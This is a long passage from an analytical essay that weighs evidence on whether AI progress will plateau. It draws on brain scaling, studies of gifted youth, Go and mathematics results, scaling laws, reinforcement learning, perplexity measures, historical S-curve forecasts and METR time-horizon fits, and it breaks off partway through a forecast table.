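Comparing people with chimpanzees suggests that returns to brainpower can be steep. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1.5 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel predicts that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Yet people have planned and made trips to the Moon, which no chimpanzee could do.

If intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, tripling the hardware gives about half the gain of a tenfold increase. If that gain explains the whole difference between a chimpanzee and a person, further tenfold increases could matter enormously. Otherwise, something besides hardware must have improved.

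Researchers disagree about whether human abilities come mainly from more neurons or from better algorithms. Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with the number of neurons one would expect in a primate brain of its size, and suggests that this number alone may account for human abilities. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference is in the brain's algorithms, because selection can change an organ's size quickly, and if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an early hominin into a modern human, it would probably have happened much sooner. Human brains also differ somewhat in their proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. On both accounts, a large gain in ability needed only a modest increase in hardware,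 which counts against the view that each small gain must require exponentially more resources.

Yudkowsky argues that because human ancestors' brains grew, better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its present work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and keep the saving. Instead, average brain volume within the genus *Homo* rose from about 600 cubic centimetres to 1,350, although two later species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half the brain mass of modern humans.

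Diminishing returns can also depend on the design. In rodents, ten times as many neurons require a brain about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get larger. In primates, the brain becomes only ten or eleven times as heavy. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh around 30 kilograms. A biologist who knew only rodents would put the practical limit on the number of neurons much too low, even with good data.

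The ape comparison mixes individual intelligence with culture, which is its main weakness. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people pass on what they learn through speech and writing, so the Moon landing drew on the work of many generations. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, tripling brain size again might bring much less. Yudkowsky raises this objection and answers that people may be only just past the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another the way AI systems could. Nobody knows how much of the gap between apes and humans is due to culture. The comparison is therefore good evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it.

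### Returns among the most able people

If people were close to a general ceiling, extra ability might already make less difference among the most able. In 2021, Brown, Wai and Chabris found no threshold above which more ability stops helping, though many people believe there is one, often at an IQ of 120. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life for 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies, the earliest begun in 1957. A straight-line relationship with ability explained, on average, between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing for a curve typically explained only another 0.1%.

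Those samples represented the general population, so only about five people in a group that size would be in the top 1 in 10,000. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971, searched for such people. It gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to 12- and 13-year-olds who were already in the top 3% on school tests. Ordinary tests bunch these children near the maximum score, but their SAT scores were as spread out as those of students four or five years older.

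The differences still mattered decades later. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that in 20-year follow-ups, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT held a doctorate (a category that included law and medical degrees). Among those who had scored at least 700, roughly the top 1 in 10,000, 50% held one. The national figure was 1%.

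*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) also compares more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%. Twenty-five years after the test, the top quarter of this group were more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes. Of the top quarter, 13.2% had patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, so their odds of having one were about three times as high. Similar differences appeared when researchers accounted for participants' degrees and universities.

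Some of this advantage may come from opportunity. The study offered its participants special teaching, and abler students tend to gain more from such help. Several of the outcomes are also competitive. Only 5% of people can be in the top 5% of earners, so a little extra ability could move someone into that group without adding much to what society knows or produces.

Even a perfect study of people would be weak evidence about minds outside the human range. Human brains are all built to much the same plan, so they cover only a short stretch of the curve, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may affect both. Von Neumann was exceptionally intelligent without having a brain twice the normal size. These studies make a plateau within the human range unlikely, but they can't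 show how much a mind would gain from a hundred times the resources.

### What happened when AI reached human level

AI provides a more direct test. If human ability were close to a general ceiling, AI's progress should slow as it approached the level of the best people, and it should then surpass them slightly or not at all. Some tasks fit this pattern, such as noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, but in Go, AI surpassed the best players by a wide margin.

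In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger version needed 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, and after 40 days it beat Master by 89 games to 11. Progress slowed, but only after the program had far surpassed human players.

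A system can be far above human level on average and still have flaws that a person can exploit. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another superhuman Go program, with a strategy that researchers had discovered by training an AI to look for KataGo's weaknesses.

Mathematics is a much broader test than Go, which is one game with fixed rules. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro a score of 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name reached 98% within about a year of the first result. Epoch AI had revised the problem set by then, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise of 60 points.

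OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no sign of this, since the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Even a score close to 100% can't measure how far above human level a model is, because people wrote the problems and already knew the answers.

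Open problems avoid that difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open for 167 years. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

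Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But if Claude had contributed no more than another good mathematician would have, it would be surprising for the pair to succeed where generations of good mathematicians had failed.

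Some of the advantage may have been stamina rather than insight. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version of the argument for human readers passed 250,000 pages and was unreadable. A mind that can keep an argument of that length consistent exceeds human ability in at least one useful sense, even if a human could manage every individual step.

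In both fields, as in chess, a computer can check its own attempts and learn from the successful ones. This is much harder when only a person can judge the result, such as when choosing which scientific question is worth ten years of work. AI progress could still slow near human level on such tasks, and forecasters disagree about whether AI research will follow the same path as mathematics.

But a general ceiling at human level would have applied to Go and mathematics too. These results are strong evidence that no such ceiling exists, but they give little indication of how far above us a real ceiling might be. Even in Go, where perfect play exists in principle, nobody knows how many games the best program would lose to a perfect player.

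## Experiments on what more computing power buys

Records in Go and mathematics prove that AI can pass human level, but they give little idea of how much computing power each further gain requires. Researchers can measure this by training the same kind of system with different amounts of computing power and comparing the results. Nearly all such experiments show diminishing returns on some scale, and the same results often show steady or even increasing returns on another.

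### Strength at board games

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Like Thorstad, he noted that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen only linearly while computing power grew exponentially, and he added that chess algorithms had improved about as fast as computing power. Felten suggested that designing machines may be like chess, so that exponential gains in a designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in its designs. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would rise barely faster than a straight line. Felten considered such diminishing returns very plausible but not certain.

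Other fields show the same pattern. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) found that steady improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration required exponential growth in computing power. Their data are historical, though, and programmers were also improving the software over the same years.

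The AI researcher Andy Jones ran a cleaner test in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied the amount of training and the size of the board. Once a program had begun to learn, ten times as much computing power added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling.

On the logarithmic rating scale that Ord describes, a player rated D points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1. A player with a 100-point lead therefore wins 64% of games, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The table applies Andy Jones's result to a program playing an otherwise identical opponent that has had less training.

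| Computing power compared with opponent | Elo advantage | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 151 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 4 times | 301 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| 8 times | 452 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 16 times | 602 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The percentage of games won flattens towards 100%. The Elo advantage rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing power, so each extra point takes more computing power than the last. But the odds of winning rise faster than computing power, with sixteen times the computing power giving thirty-two times the odds. Someone could therefore cite this experiment as evidence of a plateau, diminishing returns or increasing returns, depending on the measure.

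Andy Jones's programs eventually played perfectly on each board, so they reached a real ceiling. Every extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. The ceiling therefore depended on the game, and the same learning method had much more room to improve on a larger board.

Felten's step from chess to self-improvement also depends on the scale. Suppose a machine's yearly output as a designer is the base-10 logarithm of its intelligence, and it starts with an intelligence of 1,000, so its output is 3. If that means adding three units a year, the machine will have reached only about 1,009 after three years. But Elo points stand for multiplications, so the 3 could equally mean three doublings in the first year. The machine would then reach 8,000 after one year, about 120,000 after two and about four million after three. We can't tell from the chess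 record which to expect, because nobody knows what one point of design skill adds to the next machine.

Changing the scale of measurement can't alter when a machine first proves a given theorem or beats a given opponent. Ord adds that it can't create or remove a mathematical singularity, as long as each measure grows without limit whenever the other does.

### Predicting text

Language models are usually judged by how well they predict text. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

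In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss follows a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each doubling of computing power cut the loss by 3.4%, and this pattern held over many orders of magnitude. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted a law in which loss can't fall below a certain floor, because even a perfect model can't be certain of the next word. The rest of the loss, called the reducible error, shrinks as models get larger and train on more text. The fitted exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text, which combine into an exponent of about 0.154 for computing power when it is divided optimally between the two.

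The two exponents imply very different costs. If reducible error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is computing power, then cutting it by 10% multiplies the required computing power by

0.9^(−1/a)

Under the 2020 law, which has an exponent of 0.05, cutting the reducible error by 10% takes 0.9^(−20), or 8.2, times as much computing power. With an exponent of 0.154, it takes about twice as much. Halving the error takes about a million times as much under the 2020 law and about 90 times as much with the larger exponent. The comparison isn't exact, since the 2020 law has no floor and treats the whole loss as reducible.

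Hoffmann's team also found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The team's model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that was trained with the same computing power, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text. Some of the apparent inefficiency of scaling had come from this poor balance between model size and training text.

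Even on the more favourable law, returns diminish. Ten successive cuts of 10% take about a thousand times the computing power and remove 65% of the reducible error. Another thousandfold increase removes only 23% of the original amount. Total loss levels off at a floor set by the unpredictability of text. A model close to that floor would predict text very well, but the equation doesn't indicate what else it could do.

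### Trial and error, and longer thinking

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024 also write out long reasoning before they answer, so they can use more computing power on each question.

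OpenAI published charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, whether that power was used for reinforcement learning or for thinking. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord found that the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much training. He estimated that a gain as large as that between successive numbered GPT models would need something like a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

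Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because companies started from so little. If pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning 0.01, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total cost by 9%. Once both cost 1 unit, the same increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. Reinforcement learning also gives the model little information per attempt. The model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token.

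A different drawback of longer thinking is that users pay for it with every question. In tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, using 172 times as much computing power raised the score of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model from 75.7% to 87.5%. This cut the number of wrong answers by almost half, even though the gain in score looks like a poor return.

The largest published experiment on reinforcement learning found S-curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours and fitted a sigmoid to each method's results. The curves were regular enough to forecast a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its early stages. Some changes of method only brought a model to its plateau sooner, while others raised the plateau. So a method can have a predictable ceiling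 without limiting later methods. However, the experiment measured success rates, which can't exceed 100%, so the curves had to level off eventually.

Ord's slopes come from one company's first reasoning model and one test, so they are weak evidence about later methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that reinforcement learning gave each company one such acceleration, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, reinforcement learning will not keep raising the pace of progress, but a single rise in pace is still far from a plateau.

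Ord also thinks that in fields where no program can check the answer, the present approach might level off even with unlimited computing power.

The third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026, concludes that scaling is reaching its limits. According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), the twelve-member panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new, high-quality data are running short and computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

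This is a forecast that one source of progress will weaken, not that AI will level off. Evidence from Anthropic gives some support to the panel's expectation about algorithms. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had assumed much more. Scaling experiments hold the method fixed, so they leave out gains from better algorithms.

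### Why a fraction of a percent can matter

The main reply to all these flattening curves is that small gains in reliability compound. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the system completes each step correctly with probability p. Its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. The length at which it has an even chance is

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

A system with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks ten times as long. On a task of 100 steps, its chance of success rises from 37% to 90%.

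*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on language models. The team wanted to measure whether a model can carry out a long task, separately from whether it can work out a plan, so they gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received some words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a short test would have found little difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer.

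The experiment also showed that the simple formula is too optimistic, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team varied the number of mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers, then tested the models on a later turn. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a test of how many steps a model could complete in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

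The formula can also underestimate how many steps a system can handle, since a system that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Many jobs require better than an even chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, a system that has to succeed 80% of the time can handle only 22 steps.

Compounding removes the ceiling at 100%, but it doesn't by itself make computing power more productive. When mistakes are rare, task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate fell with computing power as slowly as reducible loss does in Hoffmann's law, doubling computing power would lengthen tasks by only 11%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would take more than three million times as much computing power. Even with training compute growing fivefold a year, tasks would lengthen by only 28% a year.

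The time horizons that METR measures have grown far faster than that. Error rates on useful tasks must therefore have fallen faster than the law for predicting text implies, or better training methods must account for much of the growth. Sinha and colleagues are right that a flat accuracy curve can hide large practical gains, but those gains may still be expensive.

Completing longer tasks is also only one kind of progress. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested. A system that never made a bookkeeping error could keep accounts forever and still be unable to make a scientific discovery.

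### Which measure should count

Sometimes the test itself produces the S-curve. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, but GPT-4o scored only 88.7% and GPT-4.1 only 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The flattening therefore doesn't show whether the models had stopped improving.

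OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use a measure that doesn't run out in this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques for building AI draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a vast body of text. He proposes perplexity as a shared measure that companies could use to agree on limits to how fast they advance, and he publishes OpenAI's own figures.

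Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange by 机器之心.

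| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, though loss alone would have suggested that progress had stalled. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at prediction but scored well below o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

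In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The ECI showed no acceleration of that size.

The steep fall has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall was a single correction and is a poor guide to the future. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but expresses doubt about it. OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of its own code,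 and recent models train more heavily on code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's later suggestion that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. That ability shows up in tests of finished models but not in loss.

Anyone can download and measure open-weight models, so they allow an independent check. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 of them, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open-weight models. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's sample. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a perplexity curve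 leaves out about half of recent progress.

The floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is also unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's problems. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. If the floor is zero, that removed 16% of the reducible error. If the floor is 0.6, it removed 47%. With Hoffmann's exponent, which may not hold for OpenAI's code, a 16% reduction would be equivalent to about three times as much computing power, and a 47% reduction to about sixty times. Without knowing the floor, we can't tell from the loss curve how near the models are to the best possible prediction.

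The ECI has no such floor, but its units also depend on assumptions. It rates models against tests much as Elo rates players against opponents, so a fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor. Linear growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and both descriptions are equally correct.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup is the measure most relevant to the S-curve argument. How much better a model predicts text may not match how much time it saves in building the next model. For example, a model that predicts text only slightly better than its predecessor could still halve that time.

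## S-curves fitted to past technologies and to AI progress

Besides running scaling experiments, researchers can look for a ceiling by plotting capability over time, fitting an S-curve to the points and reading off where the curve flattens. Forecasters have used this method for about a century and more recently applied it to AI.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose two quantities start at 1, follow the logistic equation and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000,000.

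| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 100 | 512,000 |

After three years, the two curves are at about 7.5 and 8.0, a difference of about 6%. But the first reaches its inflection point at about 6.6 years and the second at about 19.9 years.

An analyst who knew that the first quantity was following a logistic curve could try to calculate its ceiling from how much its growth had slowed. The growth rate on such a curve falls below its initial value k by the fraction A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling, so the ceiling equals the current level divided by that fraction. After three years the level is 7.5 and the growth rate has fallen by 7.5%, which gives a ceiling of 100. But if the analyst measured the fall as 2.5%, the calculated ceiling would be 300. A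 measurement of 12.5% would give 60, and a measurement of zero would give no ceiling. Very different ceilings imply almost the same data, which statisticians call an identification problem.

Errors in the measured level also make the two curves hard to tell apart. If a single reading can be wrong by a factor of two, it can't distinguish the curves until they differ by that much, which happens after 6.7 years, when the lower curve has just passed its inflection point. The same is true of any logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, because at the inflection point it is at about half the level that unbroken exponential growth would have reached. Averaging many readings helps, but mainly if some come from the part of the curve that visibly bends.

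### A century of S-curve forecasts

An S-curve can forecast badly even when it is fitted to data that reach the bend. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen American censuses from 1790 to 1910. Their curve had its inflection point in 1914 and a ceiling of about 197 million people. It did well for thirty years, giving 149 million for 1950, when the census counted 151 million. But births had risen after the Second World War, and by 1960 the curve was 20 million too low. The population passed the predicted ceiling in the late 1960s and is now more than 330 million.

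Pearl and Reed underestimated population growth, the opposite of the mistake behind the 1960 forecast of an infinite world population. Both curves fit the past well, but they failed when people changed how many children they had. A fitted ceiling holds only while the conditions that produced the data persist.

Some technologies level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, uses the airspeed record as an example. Jets replaced propellers, each type of engine improved until it neared its limits, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Alexander blames this partly on economics and regulation, since nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one. The plateau also depends on what counts as an aircraft. The rocket-powered X-15 flew twice as fast in 1967, but its flights don't count towards the record because a bomber had to carry it into the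 air.

In other cases, forecasters expected a plateau far too early. Alexander points to the International Energy Agency, whose annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed growth in solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on government policy, but many readers treated them as forecasts. The United Nations similarly kept projecting that birth rates would level off in countries where they continued to fall.

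These examples show that a trend can continue long after experts expect it to bend. They don't show how often that happens, because Alexander chose them as notable mistakes. Anyone who extrapolated the airspeed record in 1976 would have made the opposite mistake. A fair test would need a list of S-curve forecasts that someone compiled without knowing how they turned out.

### Modis, Kurzweil and stacked curves

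Kurzweil, who traced Moore's law through a series of S-curves, expects new technologies to keep replacing old ones, so that progress as a whole accelerates. The physicist Theodore Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself be part of a larger S-curve.

In 2002 Modis collected thirteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and used the shrinking gaps between milestones to estimate how fast complexity was growing. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve, and preferred the logistic. On that curve, complexity was already growing at its maximum rate and would grow more slowly from then on. Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change would keep accelerating.

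The data can't settle this argument. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so once Modis had placed the present near its midpoint, the curve had to slow in the future as it had accelerated in the past. He also concluded that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but a list of milestones is weak evidence for that. Kurzweil's reading is weak too, because people remember recent events in more detail, which makes recent milestones look closer together than they should.

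As with computer chips, the disagreement is about whether the next technology will arrive on time. If the gaps between technologies keep lengthening, the combined curve flattens too, even if each technology adds the same gain. The earlier curves provide little information about how long the next gap will be.

### How METR measures time horizons

For AI, the most disputed curve is METR's chart of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so unlike a test score it has no maximum.

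METR first gives each task to several professionals and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. The version of the test in use from early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of these tasks lacked usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

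An AI then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, METR fits

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. Suppose each doubling of task length halves an AI's odds of success, and its time horizon is an hour. It would then succeed on a third of two-hour tasks, two-thirds of half-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks.

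The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge of the project could do in two hours.

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which amounts to an exponential curve. In March 2025, the fit showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019.

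The scale is less even than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how AI difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors started in this easier range. This may have exaggerated progress for a while, but it can't explain growth beyond half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

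### A fitted inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

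That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve directly to the time horizons, while METR fits the logarithms. A 50% error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is 2 minutes, but a 50% error on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about 69 minutes. Once the errors are squared, the second counts more than a thousand times as much. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models, which covered about a year and happened to lie near a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods minimise different errors, and that they judged every fit on the data used to make it.

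They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base model's ability, r is the ability added by training in step-by-step reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because gains from reasoning sped up just as gains from the base models slowed. This resembles Kurzweil's stacked S-curves, except that the model includes no third curve to continue the growth.

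Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and then plateaus. But on a logarithmic scale, the curve in their proof only bends downwards, because each component's growth rate falls from the start. Measured time horizons grew faster after 2024, and the theorem can't reproduce that speed-up. The model they fitted can, because it adds reasoning partway through.

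The paper is inconsistent about how much it claims. The abstract says that the data do not support exponential growth, and the conclusion describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". Elsewhere the team calls continued exponential growth plausible, says it is not making a rigorous forecast, and asks others to check both curves against new data.

Those data arrived quickly. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, so the ceiling of the single S-curve can't have been much above twice GPT-5's time horizon, or about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though the true figure could easily have been lower. About two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated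 AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above the fitted ceiling.

The two-part model's forecast held up longer because it stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. By November, time horizons were well above even the old exponential. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, doubling every seven months, would have reached about ten hours by then. METR measured up to 27 hours, although on a different set of tasks.

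Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, so someone could still defend their forecast by saying that one did. Unless the forecaster specifies in advance what would count as a breakthrough, almost any later growth is compatible with the theory.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data produce "wildly different asymptotes". The two example curves above have this second problem. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling at a higher level.

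*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows this with a Bayesian analysis, which produces a range of probable forecasts rather than one. The analysis uses a method from educational testing to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. It assumes four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, a quadratic and a power law allow faster growth, and the fourth shape levels off at a ceiling.

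All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally accurately, and their probabilities matched actual success rates about equally well. But their forecasts are very different. The table gives the average date at which the time horizon reaches each length, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential time horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
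| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
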